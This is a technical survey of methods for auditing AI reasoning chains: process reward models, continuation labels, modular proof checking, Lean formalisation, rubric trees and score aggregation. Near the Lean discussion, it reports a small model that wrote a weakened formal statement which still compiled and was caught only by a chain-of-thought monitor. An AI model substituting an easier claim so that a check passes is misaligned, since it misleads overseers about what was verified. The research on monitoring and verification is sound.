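*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of continuations needed with a method called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. OmegaPRM takes a chain with a wrong answer and samples continuations from the midpoint. If any reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. Each probe halves the range, so a 200-step chain needs about 8 probes, or 128 continuations, instead of 3,200.

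Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labels as scoring every prefix, with the same amount of computation. An auditor checking one chain should not expect that gain. The solutions were divided into about 16 pieces, so binary search needs 4 probes instead of 16, which reduces the work only fourfold. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from reusing continuations. When a continuation reaches a wrong answer, OmegaPRM can search it for errors too, which provides more training data but no more information about the original chain.

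Work in 2025 reduced the computation needed for the search and applied it more widely. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) examined 22,000 wrong continuations and found that the first error's position was strongly related to the problem's difficulty. Its search therefore starts at the position predicted from the difficulty instead of at the midpoint. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) samples more continuations from prefixes whose scores are uncertain. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used binary search to help build a dataset of 773,000 labelled examples for problems that include images.

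### When continuation scores mislead

All of these methods require a known correct answer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out open-ended tasks, and it also rules out most questions for which someone would want an audit, such as proofs, which have no short final answer to compare with, and new research questions, whose answers are unknown. In practice, developers use continuations to label chains for questions that already have answers, train a process reward model on the labels, and then apply the model to other questions, so the audit depends on the model also being accurate on those questions.

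Even when the answer is known, a score measures the chance of solving the problem from a given point, not whether the last step is right. A model can recover from an error, so a bad step may score well. It can also fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is hard.

Suppose a problem is so difficult that continuations from a sound prefix succeed only 5% of the time. With R = 16, there is a 0.95¹⁶ = 44% chance that none succeeds, which makes the hard label wrong. Now suppose a prefix contains an error, but the model corrects it in 5% of continuations. There is a 56% chance that at least one succeeds, which also makes the hard label wrong. No number of continuations can separate the two prefixes, because their true success rates are the same. With 64 continuations, each has a 96% chance of a positive label, so sampling more makes the label more reliable for the sound prefix but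 less reliable for the faulty one. This may be why the hard labels in Math-Shepherd became less accurate with more than four continuations per step.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem. One chain is meant to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. It correctly gets 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A process reward model trained on continuation labels gave this step a score of 0.89, presumably because continuations often recover from such errors. In another chain, the same model gave only 0.40 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

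They also compared hard labels with human labels for PRM800K problems, using eight continuations per step. The labels matched for only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models did not reliably do better. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct, so if the tested steps had a similar mix, labelling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often.

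Whether continuation labels place the first error too early or too late depends on how well the model can solve the problem. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with human labels of the first error in the 3,400 chains of the ProcessBench benchmark, and measured how often the model answered each question correctly from scratch. When it rarely did, the labels tended to place the error too early, because the model kept failing even after sound steps. The labels were more accurate when the model usually succeeded, but their mistakes tended to place the error too late, because a strong model can repair the first error or two and fails only after more have built up.

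One remedy is to compare a score with what the model could achieve without the steps being scored. Ding, Shi and colleagues divide each score near the apparent error by the model's success rate when it starts from the problem alone, and cap the result at 1. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and a prefix scores 0.1, the adjusted score is 0.5. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies continuation labels to writing software tests, compares the score after a step with the score before it. Human reviewers changed 46 of the 450 labels they checked, or about 10%. They were correcting existing labels, which probably produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

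These adjustments don't help when a problem is so hard that nearly every score is zero. SCAN avoids this by using only questions the model solves fairly often, and OmegaPRM leaves out questions that are too hard or too easy. A developer building a training set can filter questions this way, but an auditor has to assess whatever chain they are given.

Binary search also assumes that scores stay above zero until the first error and at zero afterwards, though they can rise and fall before the error. In an example from Luo and colleagues, prefixes of four, six and seven steps score 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the error is in step 7. But if a sound prefix scores zero by chance, or a continuation recovers from an error, the search moves to the wrong half and never returns. If each of eight probes independently has a 5% chance of misleading the search, it finds the right step only about 66% of the time.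 Scoring every prefix of a 200-step chain takes 25 times as many probes, but a single zero among positive scores would then stand out as a likely scoring error.

The search also cannot start when the final answer is right, because the complete chain then scores 1. An auditor could still score every prefix, but errors that did not prevent the right answer would be easy to miss. The SCAN team did not score every prefix because eight continuations for each step of a ten-step chain come to 80, which they considered too much computation. Instead, they treated right-answer chains as free of errors when the model usually solved the question. That may be reasonable for easy questions, but right answers to the hard physics questions in the first section sometimes came with false steps.

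### How the labels compare

The most useful comparison of labelling methods is *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained versions of the same model on labels from continuations, labels from a language model judge that read each solution and marked the steps directly, and human labels from PRM800K.

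The team tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, where a verifier must identify the first wrong step in a faulty chain and accept every step in an error-free one. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of chain, as a percentage. In a separate test, each verifier chose the best of eight solutions to a problem, and the team counted how often the chosen answer was right.

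| Source of labels | Training samples | First error, average | First error, primary-school problems | First error, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with less than a third as much data. Continuation labels did well on primary-school problems but very badly on olympiad-level ones, as expected if they depend on the model being able to finish the problem. The comparison between continuation labels and the judge's labels is cleaner, because both sets of labels cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, so some of their advantage could come from which solutions were chosen.

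The order reverses when verifiers choose the best of eight solutions, although the differences are small and simple majority voting beat all three, at 66.2. This test rewards a verifier for picking right answers, even if the reasoning is bad. Continuation labels suit it because they measure the chance of reaching a right answer. The difference is clearest on chains with a right answer and a wrong step, where a verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 3.8% of cases and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

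This casts doubt on some earlier results. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both reported that automatic labels produced better verifiers than PRM800K did, but they measured how often the verifiers helped select a right answer. In one OmegaPRM comparison, automatic labels led by 69.4% to 67.6% on 500 problems, a difference of nine problems. The ProcessBench results are more relevant to an auditor who wants to find bad steps.

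Long chains may be even harder for these verifiers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a process reward model's scores became less reliable the further a step was from the end of the chain, and most steps in a 200-step chain are far from the end.

### Combining methods

Continuations and judges make different mistakes, so developers now often use them together. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A verifier trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the continuation labels. Agreement between the two methods does not prove that a label is right, since both may miss the same subtle error. Auditors also have to settle the disagreements some other way, because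 they can't discard the other 60% of samples as a developer can.

It is less clear whether the scores should be used as soft or hard labels. OmegaPRM's verifier classified steps more accurately with soft labels (70.1%) than with hard ones (63.3%), while Wang and colleagues found little difference. Zhang and colleagues also found little at first, but after they removed the solutions on which the two methods disagreed, hard labels were clearly better.

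It is also unclear how to label a step after which only one or two continuations succeed. Zhang and colleagues got better verifiers by counting any success as a positive label than by using stricter thresholds. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that positive labels with very low scores behave like wrong labels, because the few successes often come from later self-correction. Both findings could be right, since the low-scoring steps are probably a mixture of errors that the model repaired and sound steps in hard problems. Giving them all the same label would therefore mislabel some of them.

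Xie, Xu and colleagues separate the two with a judge that checks each successful continuation for an explicit correction of the step under test. A continuation that contains one no longer counts as a success for that step. In the prime-factor example, a continuation that pointed out that 481 is 13 × 37 would count as a failure. This is easier than checking the mathematics from scratch, since the continuation has already identified the mistake. Using the judge raised agreement with the human labels from 61–67% to 67–71%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the steps mislabelled. Because the judge looks for explicit corrections, it can miss a continuation that uses the right value without mentioning the error. It also can't fix the label of a sound step when every continuation from that step fails.

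A proof checker can supply labels without a known final answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line of Lean and labels the step correct if Lean accepts the line. The weak point is the translation. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line refers to the theorem in a form that the installed library does not accept, so the step gets a negative label. A wrong step could also get a positive label, since a model can silently repair a wrong proof while translating it, as the first section showed.

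Labels from different sources can also follow different rules. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over three successive points in training, the number of cases in which a LeanPRM verifier flagged a step earlier than the ProcessBench label rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper suggests that the difference in rules explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but reports no check of the early flags. If that is right, many of the flags point to real gaps and would be useful to an auditor who wants a complete explanation.

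## Splitting a long explanation into parts that can be checked alone

To judge a step, an auditor has to know what it relies on, which in a long chain may be a hundred steps back. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), several people who looked for errors in long chains could not connect premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself, branched off or gone back to change something. Language models also tend to do worse as the text gets longer.

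An auditor can make a long explanation easier to check by dividing it. The four main ways to do this are to cut the text into fixed-size chunks, summarise the explanation and check the summary, rewrite it as modules that each state their own premises, or translate it into a formal language that a program can check. Each method takes more preparation than the one before it but makes each check more precise.

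### Fixed-size chunks

Cutting an explanation into chunks requires no understanding of the argument. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, split mathematical proofs into chunks of at most k lines and had a language model check all the chunks in parallel. If any check found a serious error, they rejected the whole proof. They also applied this rule, which they call pessimistic verification, to repeated checks of an undivided proof.

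Taking a majority vote over repeated checks works badly when errors are hard to spot. Suppose a proof contains an error that a single check finds 30% of the time. If 12 checks are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%, but the chance that a majority find it is only about 4%. In practice the same model tends to miss the same errors, so the real gain from repeated checks is smaller. Still, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any check finds an error, kept improving as they added checks.

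But false alarms add up too. If each check wrongly flags a correct proof 2% of the time, and one flag is enough to reject it, 12 independent checks will reject it 22% of the time. When a chain is split into chunks, longer chains also need more checks. A 200-line chain has 34 chunks of up to six lines, so at the same false-alarm rate per chunk, the audit would reject a correct chain about half the time.

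The team also tested a progressive version meant to save work. The model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With n rounds this takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, so three rounds take at most seven. The table shows how GPT-5-mini did on 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected.

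| Method | Score | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |

Progressive checking did nearly as well as 12 full checks with a fifth of the compute. Compared with a single check, it raised the share of faulty proofs rejected from about 68% to 84% and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

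The researchers reviewed 50 cases in which one of three stronger models had rejected a proof that the dataset labelled correct. In 27 of them the model had found a critical error that the annotators had missed, in 15 the error was minor, and in 8 the objection was nonsense. Of 20 such objections from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. The pessimistic rule therefore suits a strong verifier much better than a weak one.

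The main advantage of chunks is that the auditor checks the author's own words. But a chunk may rely on anything that came before it, so it isn't really checked alone. The model receives the complete proof with every chunk, along with an instruction to focus on that part. For a 200-line proof split into 34 chunks, it reads 6,800 lines. The cuts also fall at arbitrary places, so one may separate a claim from its justification.

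Progressive checking also needs more rounds on a long chain. After three rounds, the pieces of a 200-line chain are still 50 lines long. Reducing them to about six lines takes six rounds and up to 63 checks.

### Summaries

A model's raw chain often contains false starts, repeated calculations and ideas it later drops. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) removes this material before checking by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the chain as a short series of steps. The verifier, also called OPV, then reads the problem and the summary and returns the number of the first wrong step (or −1 if it finds none) with a short explanation.

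Shorter solutions are also easier for people to label, and the team used this to collect more than 40,000 expert annotations. They spent most of the effort on cases that the verifier found difficult. In each round, the current verifier judged every solution N times, and the team calculated

consistency = (runs that gave the most common verdict)/N.

If three of eight runs flag step 2, three flag step 4 and two find no error, the consistency is 3/8. About 80% of the solutions sent to experts had low consistency. The team drew the other 20% from the high-consistency group because a verifier can be consistently wrong. Three experts judged each solution. The team kept a label only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two found an error in nearly the same place. They then trained the verifier on the new labels and started the next round.

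The team set aside 2,202 labelled solutions as a benchmark, OPV-Bench. The scores below are F1 percentages for identifying correct solutions. In the middle column, a verifier gets credit for rejecting a faulty solution even if it places the error in the wrong step.

| Verifier | Any error counts | Exact step required |
|---|---|---|
| OPV (32 billion parameters) | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model | 76.3 | 67.3 |
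| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model OPV was trained from | 75.5 | 71.1 |

OPV's win over the larger model is less impressive because its starting point had nearly matched that model on the easier measure and was already ahead on the harder one. The fairer measure of what the expert labels added is the gain over that starting point, which is 7.6 points for finding any error and 3.6 for finding the exact step. Some of the gain may also be specific to this collection, since OPV trailed Qwen3-Max-Preview at finding the exact step on the older ProcessBench benchmark, by 76.8 to 79.9.

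These results don't show whether summarising helps, because every verifier in the table read the same summaries. The main argument for summarising is that it saves labour. The summaries in OPV-Bench average about seven steps, which an expert can check far faster than the full chains of reasoning.

A verifier that reads only a summary judges an argument that may be better or worse than the original. Wu and colleagues found that the summaries models write at the end of their own reasoning left out crucial steps. To save money, they later used such summaries anyway to check 674,000 mathematical answers in a popular training dataset. Their verifier, OPV, flagged 53,700 answers, and experts reviewed 50 of those. Six of the 50 were correct solutions, and in two of those six, the summary had introduced the gap that OPV flagged.

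A summary that hides an error is more dangerous, because nothing gets flagged and nobody looks again. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 make this hard to avoid. They ask for a solution with no logical gaps but forbid adding anything that was not in the original, so the model cannot follow both instructions if the original has a gap. A summariser could also fix an error silently, as models sometimes do when they translate a proof into Lean.

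Summaries also remove evidence about where an answer came from. *ODSA* (2026), a system in which several models work on one problem, instructs its summariser to "State the logic, not the search". Suppose a model calculates n³ − n for n = 3, 5 and 7, gets 24, 120 and 336, guesses that the result is divisible by 24 for every odd n, and only then looks for a proof. The summary would contain the proof and omit the guess. An auditor could use it to check whether the argument works, but would need the original chain to find out how the model reached its answer.

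### Modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting a proof into modules along the divisions in its argument. The result is structured like a formal proof but written in ordinary mathematical language. Each module contains a set of premises, a conclusion, and an argument meant to lead from the premises to the conclusion.

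Two structures connect the modules: a dependency graph and a scope forest. If module A uses the conclusion of module B, the dependency graph has an arrow from A to B. The graph must not contain a loop, because a loop would be a circular argument. The scope forest records which modules inherit premises from which. If a theorem begins "let n be an odd integer", the modules under it can use that premise without repeating it. A module has at most one parent in the forest, so it cannot inherit conflicting premises from two parents.

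Here is a small proof with three levels. Its conclusion is that n³ − n is divisible by 48 for every odd integer n, which is false because n = 3 gives 24.

| Module | Conclusion | Argument | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | n³ − n is divisible by 48 | n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). Proposition 1 gives a factor of 16 and Proposition 2 a factor of 3. | Passes |
| Proposition 1 | (n − 1)(n + 1) is divisible by 16 | By Lemma 1.2, n − 1 and n + 1 are divisible by 4, and 4 × 4 = 16. | Fails |
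| Lemma 1.1 | n − 1 and n + 1 are even | n is odd. | Passes |
| Lemma 1.2 | One of n − 1 and n + 1 is divisible by 4 | By Lemma 1.1 they are consecutive even numbers, and every second even number is a multiple of 4. | Passes |
| Proposition 2 | n³ − n is divisible by 3 | It is a product of three consecutive integers, and one of them is a multiple of 3. | Passes |

The theorem supplies the premise that n is odd, and every other module inherits it. Lemmas 1.1 and 1.2 are both under Proposition 1 in the scope forest, but the dependency graph also has an arrow from Lemma 1.2 to Lemma 1.1.

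The verifier of Proposition 1 receives the inherited premise, the cited lemma, and the proposition's conclusion and argument. With so little text, it is easy to see that Lemma 1.2 covers only one of the two numbers and that the argument uses it as if it covered both. For n = 3 the numbers are 2 and 4, and their product is 8. The theorem's own module passes because the verifier takes cited results as given, so the theorem's false conclusion is a propagated error. Replacing 16 with 8 and 48 with 24 gives a correct proof.

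Barkallah and colleagues found the same kind of fault in a solution to the hardest problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution had shown that a certain set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as though it meant that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, because it doesn't contain both a number and its negative, yet its members have different signs.

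The full method has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen anything. A separate check compares each module with the original and sends unfaithful ones back, for up to three attempts in all.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call, assuming that the results it cites are correct.
3. A calibrator, which is another call to the model, compares the reported errors with the original proof. It throws out those that the rewriting introduced, and may add errors that the module checks missed.
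4. The whole process runs k times, and an error reported in any run counts.

Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the amount of text in each check need not grow with the length of the proof. Suppose each module's text has at most L characters, and no module has more than D ancestors in the scope forest. A module can cite at most L others, because each citation takes at least one character. The verifier therefore reads the module itself, at most D ancestors and at most L cited modules, which comes to roughly

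L(D + L + 1)

characters at most. The number of modules does not appear in this bound. A proof with 5,000 modules needs 100 times as many checks as one with 50, but the checks are no longer. If models make more mistakes on longer texts, each check should be more reliable than one pass over the whole proof.

The theorem assumes that someone has already divided the proof into short modules, which isn't always easy. If a result rests on 400 cases, the module that combines them has to cite all 400, unless the author adds layers that group them. The theorem also covers only the module checks. The rewriter, the calibrator and each faithfulness check still read the whole original proof, so very long proofs remain a problem for them.

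#### How well it works

The team tested the modular method on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems with a label for every step. The baseline was a single call in which the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the whole solution and marked each step. With eight runs each, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method falsely flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The length of its checks also stayed roughly constant for longer proofs, as the theorem requires. When the task was only to decide whether a proof contained any error, the modular method found more of the faulty proofs, but its precision was not consistently better.

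The eight modular runs cost $264, compared with $30 for the baseline. About a third of the $264 went on the module checks, and most of the rest went on rewriting the proofs and checking that the rewrites were faithful. Spending the difference on more baseline runs would not have reduced the baseline's false flags, because under the pessimistic rule extra runs can add flags but not remove them.

To find out which stages matter, the team removed them one at a time.

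| What they removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness checks | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Separate module checks (one call grades the whole rewrite) | Worse, but still better than the baseline |
| The calibrator's judgment of the flags | Worse than the baseline |
| The rewrite (one call per original step, with the full solution as context) | Fewer false flags, but many more missed errors |
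| The rewrite and the surrounding solution | Worse again on both counts |

Splitting the work into many small calls was not enough on its own. With one call per original step, the method needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the baseline found in one call. The rewrite helped even when a single call graded all of it, perhaps because rewriting makes hidden premises explicit. The results also depend heavily on the calibrator, which reads everything. The baseline had no calibrator in any of these tests, so part of the modular method's advantage may come from checking each flag a second time.

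The poor result for single steps seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that small chunks helped, but the two teams used different models and measured different things. Huang and colleagues counted whether a verifier rejected a faulty proof, which takes only one flag. Hard2Verify requires a flag on the error and on every step that builds on it. A verifier that finds only the original mistake would therefore do well on Huang and colleagues' test and badly on Hard2Verify.

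The method also improved results on research mathematics, but all the evidence comes from mathematical proofs. *Solver Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to theoretical physics, and avoids translation by having the solver record its work in modules from the start. Each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. The step verifier receives the new entry and those dependencies "and nothing else", along with tools for redoing calculations, so an entry that relies on something it doesn't list should fail. A second verifier then works back from the final answer to the problem statement, and any later change to the solution cancels this second verifier's approval.

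Writing in modules is more work for the author, but probably much less work than finding the argument. It removes the risk that a translator will hide or add an error. An auditor who can decide how the explanation is written should ask for modules. One who receives a finished chain will have to translate it or settle for checking it in chunks.

### Formal proofs

Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem, so the answer-key problem does not arise. For example, the kernel would accept two very different proofs that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for odd n. One follows the corrected tree above, and the other skips the lemmas and checks each of the 12 odd remainders that n can leave when divided by 24.

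OpenAI relied on the proof checker Lean when it announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow on September 8, 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and the Lean check has given mathematicians confidence in it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's figures. The agents took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced around 130 billion tokens of output. Translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. At a minute per message, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read the messages. Nobody has to read them to establish the theorem, because that depends only on the final proof.

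Formalisation has quickly become much easier. Barkallah and colleagues justify their method partly by noting that formalising research mathematics can take months or years, but formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took less than a day. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem a week earlier and "hardly caused a stir".

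A formal proof may still be very long. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A reader of Fortnow's post reports factors of about 1,000 for some results about Turing machines. Fortnow also observes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem, with a machine-checked proof, before they have written it up in a way that people can follow.

#### Checking the right statement

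Someone still has to check that the statement in the code is the intended claim. A commenter on Fortnow's post had asked better-informed people about the risk of bugs in Lean. The commenter's impression was that these bugs rarely matter unless someone is trying to exploit them, and that a wrongly coded statement is a more likely problem.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a small model that had to express in Lean a claim about polynomials of every degree. The model wrote a version that covered only degree 5 and also changed the range of some values, and the code compiled. The model had written in its reasoning that the simplification "significantly distorts the original statement", and another model monitoring that reasoning caught the problem. An auditor who saw the code and the successful check but not the reasoning would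 have had to compare the Lean statement with the original claim to notice.

Even when the formal statement is right, people may misunderstand what it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published result is narrower than the announcement suggested. The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Two assert that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. The other two assert that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed, and OpenAI proved these two. Someone who has heard only that the equations "blow up" could easily assume that no force is needed.

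The written explanation can also differ from the Lean text, as Bastounis and colleagues found. Modules make this easier to check, because an auditor can formalise just one that looks doubtful and compare its short written statement with the short Lean statement. In the divisibility example, Proposition 1 is false, so a faithful translation of it could never pass Lean's check. If a model returned a Lean proof that passed but had 8 in place of 16, the auditor would have to compare only one line instead of a whole proof.

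A proof checker is little help with most explanations, because they are not mathematics. No formal library defines what makes a software design safe or a company's forecast reasonable. Arguments in these explanations also tend to make their conclusions likely rather than certain, so even a good argument would fail a test of strict validity.

### Trees of criteria for other work

For non-mathematical work, evaluators often use a rubric tree. The root is the overall goal, each branch is a part of it, and the leaves are requirements small enough to judge one at a time. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 AI research papers, has 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

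The leaf scores usually roll up as weighted averages. If a branch has children with scores s₁, s₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, its score is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …).

The same calculation repeats at each level up to the root. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests agents on software specifications and scores a leaf 1 if the agent meets the requirement, −1 if it contradicts the requirement and 0 otherwise. One branch has three leaves with weights 2, 1 and 3. An agent that meets the first and third requirements and ignores the second scores (2 + 0 + 3)/6 = 0.833. If it contradicts the second instead, it scores (2 − 1 + 3)/6 = 0.667.

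An average score can hide a fatal error. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, with weights chosen by finance experts. The largest weight, for the accuracy of the final calculation, is only 10.36% of the total. A spreadsheet with the wrong final figure could therefore score almost 90% if everything else were perfect, even though good formatting would not help a manager who based a decision on that figure.

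An item's weight can also depend more on the shape of the tree than on the item's importance. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, divides each branch's weight equally among its children. If the root has four branches, one of which has two sub-branches, and one of these has five leaves, each leaf has a weight of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 2.5%. Adding five more leaves beside them would halve each leaf's weight. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction could then count for less than a minor requirement because it is in a more detailed part of the rubric.

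One solution is to treat some requirements as critical. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, gives the example of finding a paper and then its first author's email address. If the agent finds the wrong paper, the email address is useless. *CAP* (2026), another test of web agents, uses the same approach. If any critical child of a branch scores below 1, the branch scores 0. Otherwise, the branch gets the plain average of its other children, or 1 if it has no others. Making the final calculation critical would reduce the faulty spreadsheet's score from almost 90% to 0.

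Gates have to be used sparingly. A critical branch that scores 0.95 because of one small fault still reduces its parent to 0, and if the parent is critical too, the zero passes further up the tree. *FinProBench* (2026), which grades the work of financial agents, instead deducts points for catastrophic failures. This keeps some credit for partial success, but good marks elsewhere can make up for the failure unless the deduction is large.

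An auditor can avoid much of this by reporting the failed leaves along with the score. *PentestJudge* (2025) applies a rubric tree to the sequence of actions an agent takes while testing a computer system's security. It measured the judge's accuracy separately on each requirement and ignored the weights, so an average could not hide errors on important leaves. The task is also closer to auditing a chain, because the tree covers the agent's actions and not just its final product.

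A rubric tree resembles a tree of modules, but grading with one doesn't check whether the parts combine correctly. PaperBench assumes that meeting all of a branch's requirements achieves the branch's goal. The rubric's writer makes that judgment in advance, and the grader looks only at the leaves. In the faulty proof above, the lemmas were correct and the error was in how Proposition 1 combined them. The proof would have received full marks under a rubric with leaves only for Lemma 1.1, Lemma 1.2 and Proposition 2. To catch such errors, the rubric needs separate criteria for the inferences that join its parts.

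Rubrics also bring back part of the answer-key problem, since a good explanation can fail the criteria if it takes an approach the rubric's writer did not foresee. Broad criteria, such as whether each cost in a forecast has a stated source, allow for more approaches. They also require more judgment, so graders are more likely to disagree.

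## Scoring later steps when earlier ones may be wrong

After a verifier scores every step, the auditor has to combine the scores into a judgement of the whole chain. Averaging the scores can hide a fatal error, as it can with rubric trees, and in a chain one bad step can also invalidate every step after it.

### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rules for combining step scores take their product, the lowest score, the average or the last score. *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a verifier for several subjects, formally defines the last three rules. Some developers instead use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. The table applies each rule to a 100-step chain, the same chain with one very doubtful step, and a shorter chain.

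| Rule | 100 steps, all 0.99 | The same, but step 40 scores 0.05 | 10 steps, all 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If step 40 contains a fatal error, the middle chain is worthless, but both kinds of mean rank it above the 10-step chain. The last-step rule doesn't account for step 40 unless the final score already reflects it.

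The product of the step scores is the probability that the whole chain is right if errors are independent, or if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are. Otherwise, the true probability for the 100-step chain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 if the errors always occur together, and 0 if no two ever do, because the hundred 1% risks then add up to 100%. The minimum score is therefore the highest probability for the whole chain that is consistent with the scores.

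Multiplying the step scores also penalises detail. If a verifier never scores a step above 0.99, an explanation that spells out more steps will get a lower product. Deleting a step raises the product unless the gap lowers the scores of other steps.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how much this matters when a verifier picks the best of 32 solutions to a problem. Zheng deleted a necessary step from one solution, replaced another solution with the shortened version, and checked whether the top choice changed. For all seven verifiers on both sets of problems, it changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (range 0.7 to 26.7). The product was also less stable than the minimum and the last-step rule. In the 96% of cases where the swap could not have removed the original winner, every change was a switch to the solution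 with the missing step.

The choice of rule affected the answers much less. With one verifier, switching from the product to the geometric mean changed the selected solution for 216 of 500 competition problems, but the number of correct answers only went from 372 to 369. The choice still matters to an auditor because it determines which argument they read.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying scores from sampled continuations counts the same risk many times. If a model has an even chance of success after each of ten steps, the product is 0.001, even though the chance of success is still 0.5. They found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on continuation labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a model judge. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute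 Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) also found the last score best for a verifier trained on continuations, and attributed earlier results favouring the minimum to a different kind of label.

Other comparisons disagree, partly because they use different tests. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the minimum beat both means by a large margin when the scores measured whether steps were valid. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best for choosing among eight solutions to problems with images. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average did slightly better than the minimum at choosing solutions, but the developers used the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. That reason also applies to auditing, and the minimum shows an auditor which step to check first.

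### What to assume about earlier steps

These rules take the step scores as given, but a step's score depends on what the verifier assumes about earlier steps. For example, the faulty algebra chain in the first section ends with x = 5. A verifier that accepts all earlier steps as premises will give that last step full marks, and the last-step rule will then pass the whole chain.

Using only the statements in the question as premises avoids this mistake, but the verifier will then reject many sound steps late in a long argument, because few of them follow from the question in a single inference.

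ROSCOE and ReCEval, two older sets of automatic scores for reasoning chains, compare a step with earlier claims one at a time. According to DebugML, the website of the group behind ARES, these comparisons can still rely on a false claim and can miss errors that appear only when several claims are combined. For example, the claim that Erik Watts's father was born in 1940 is consistent with Erik being the son of Bill Watts, and with Bill Watts being born in 1939, but it contradicts the two facts together.

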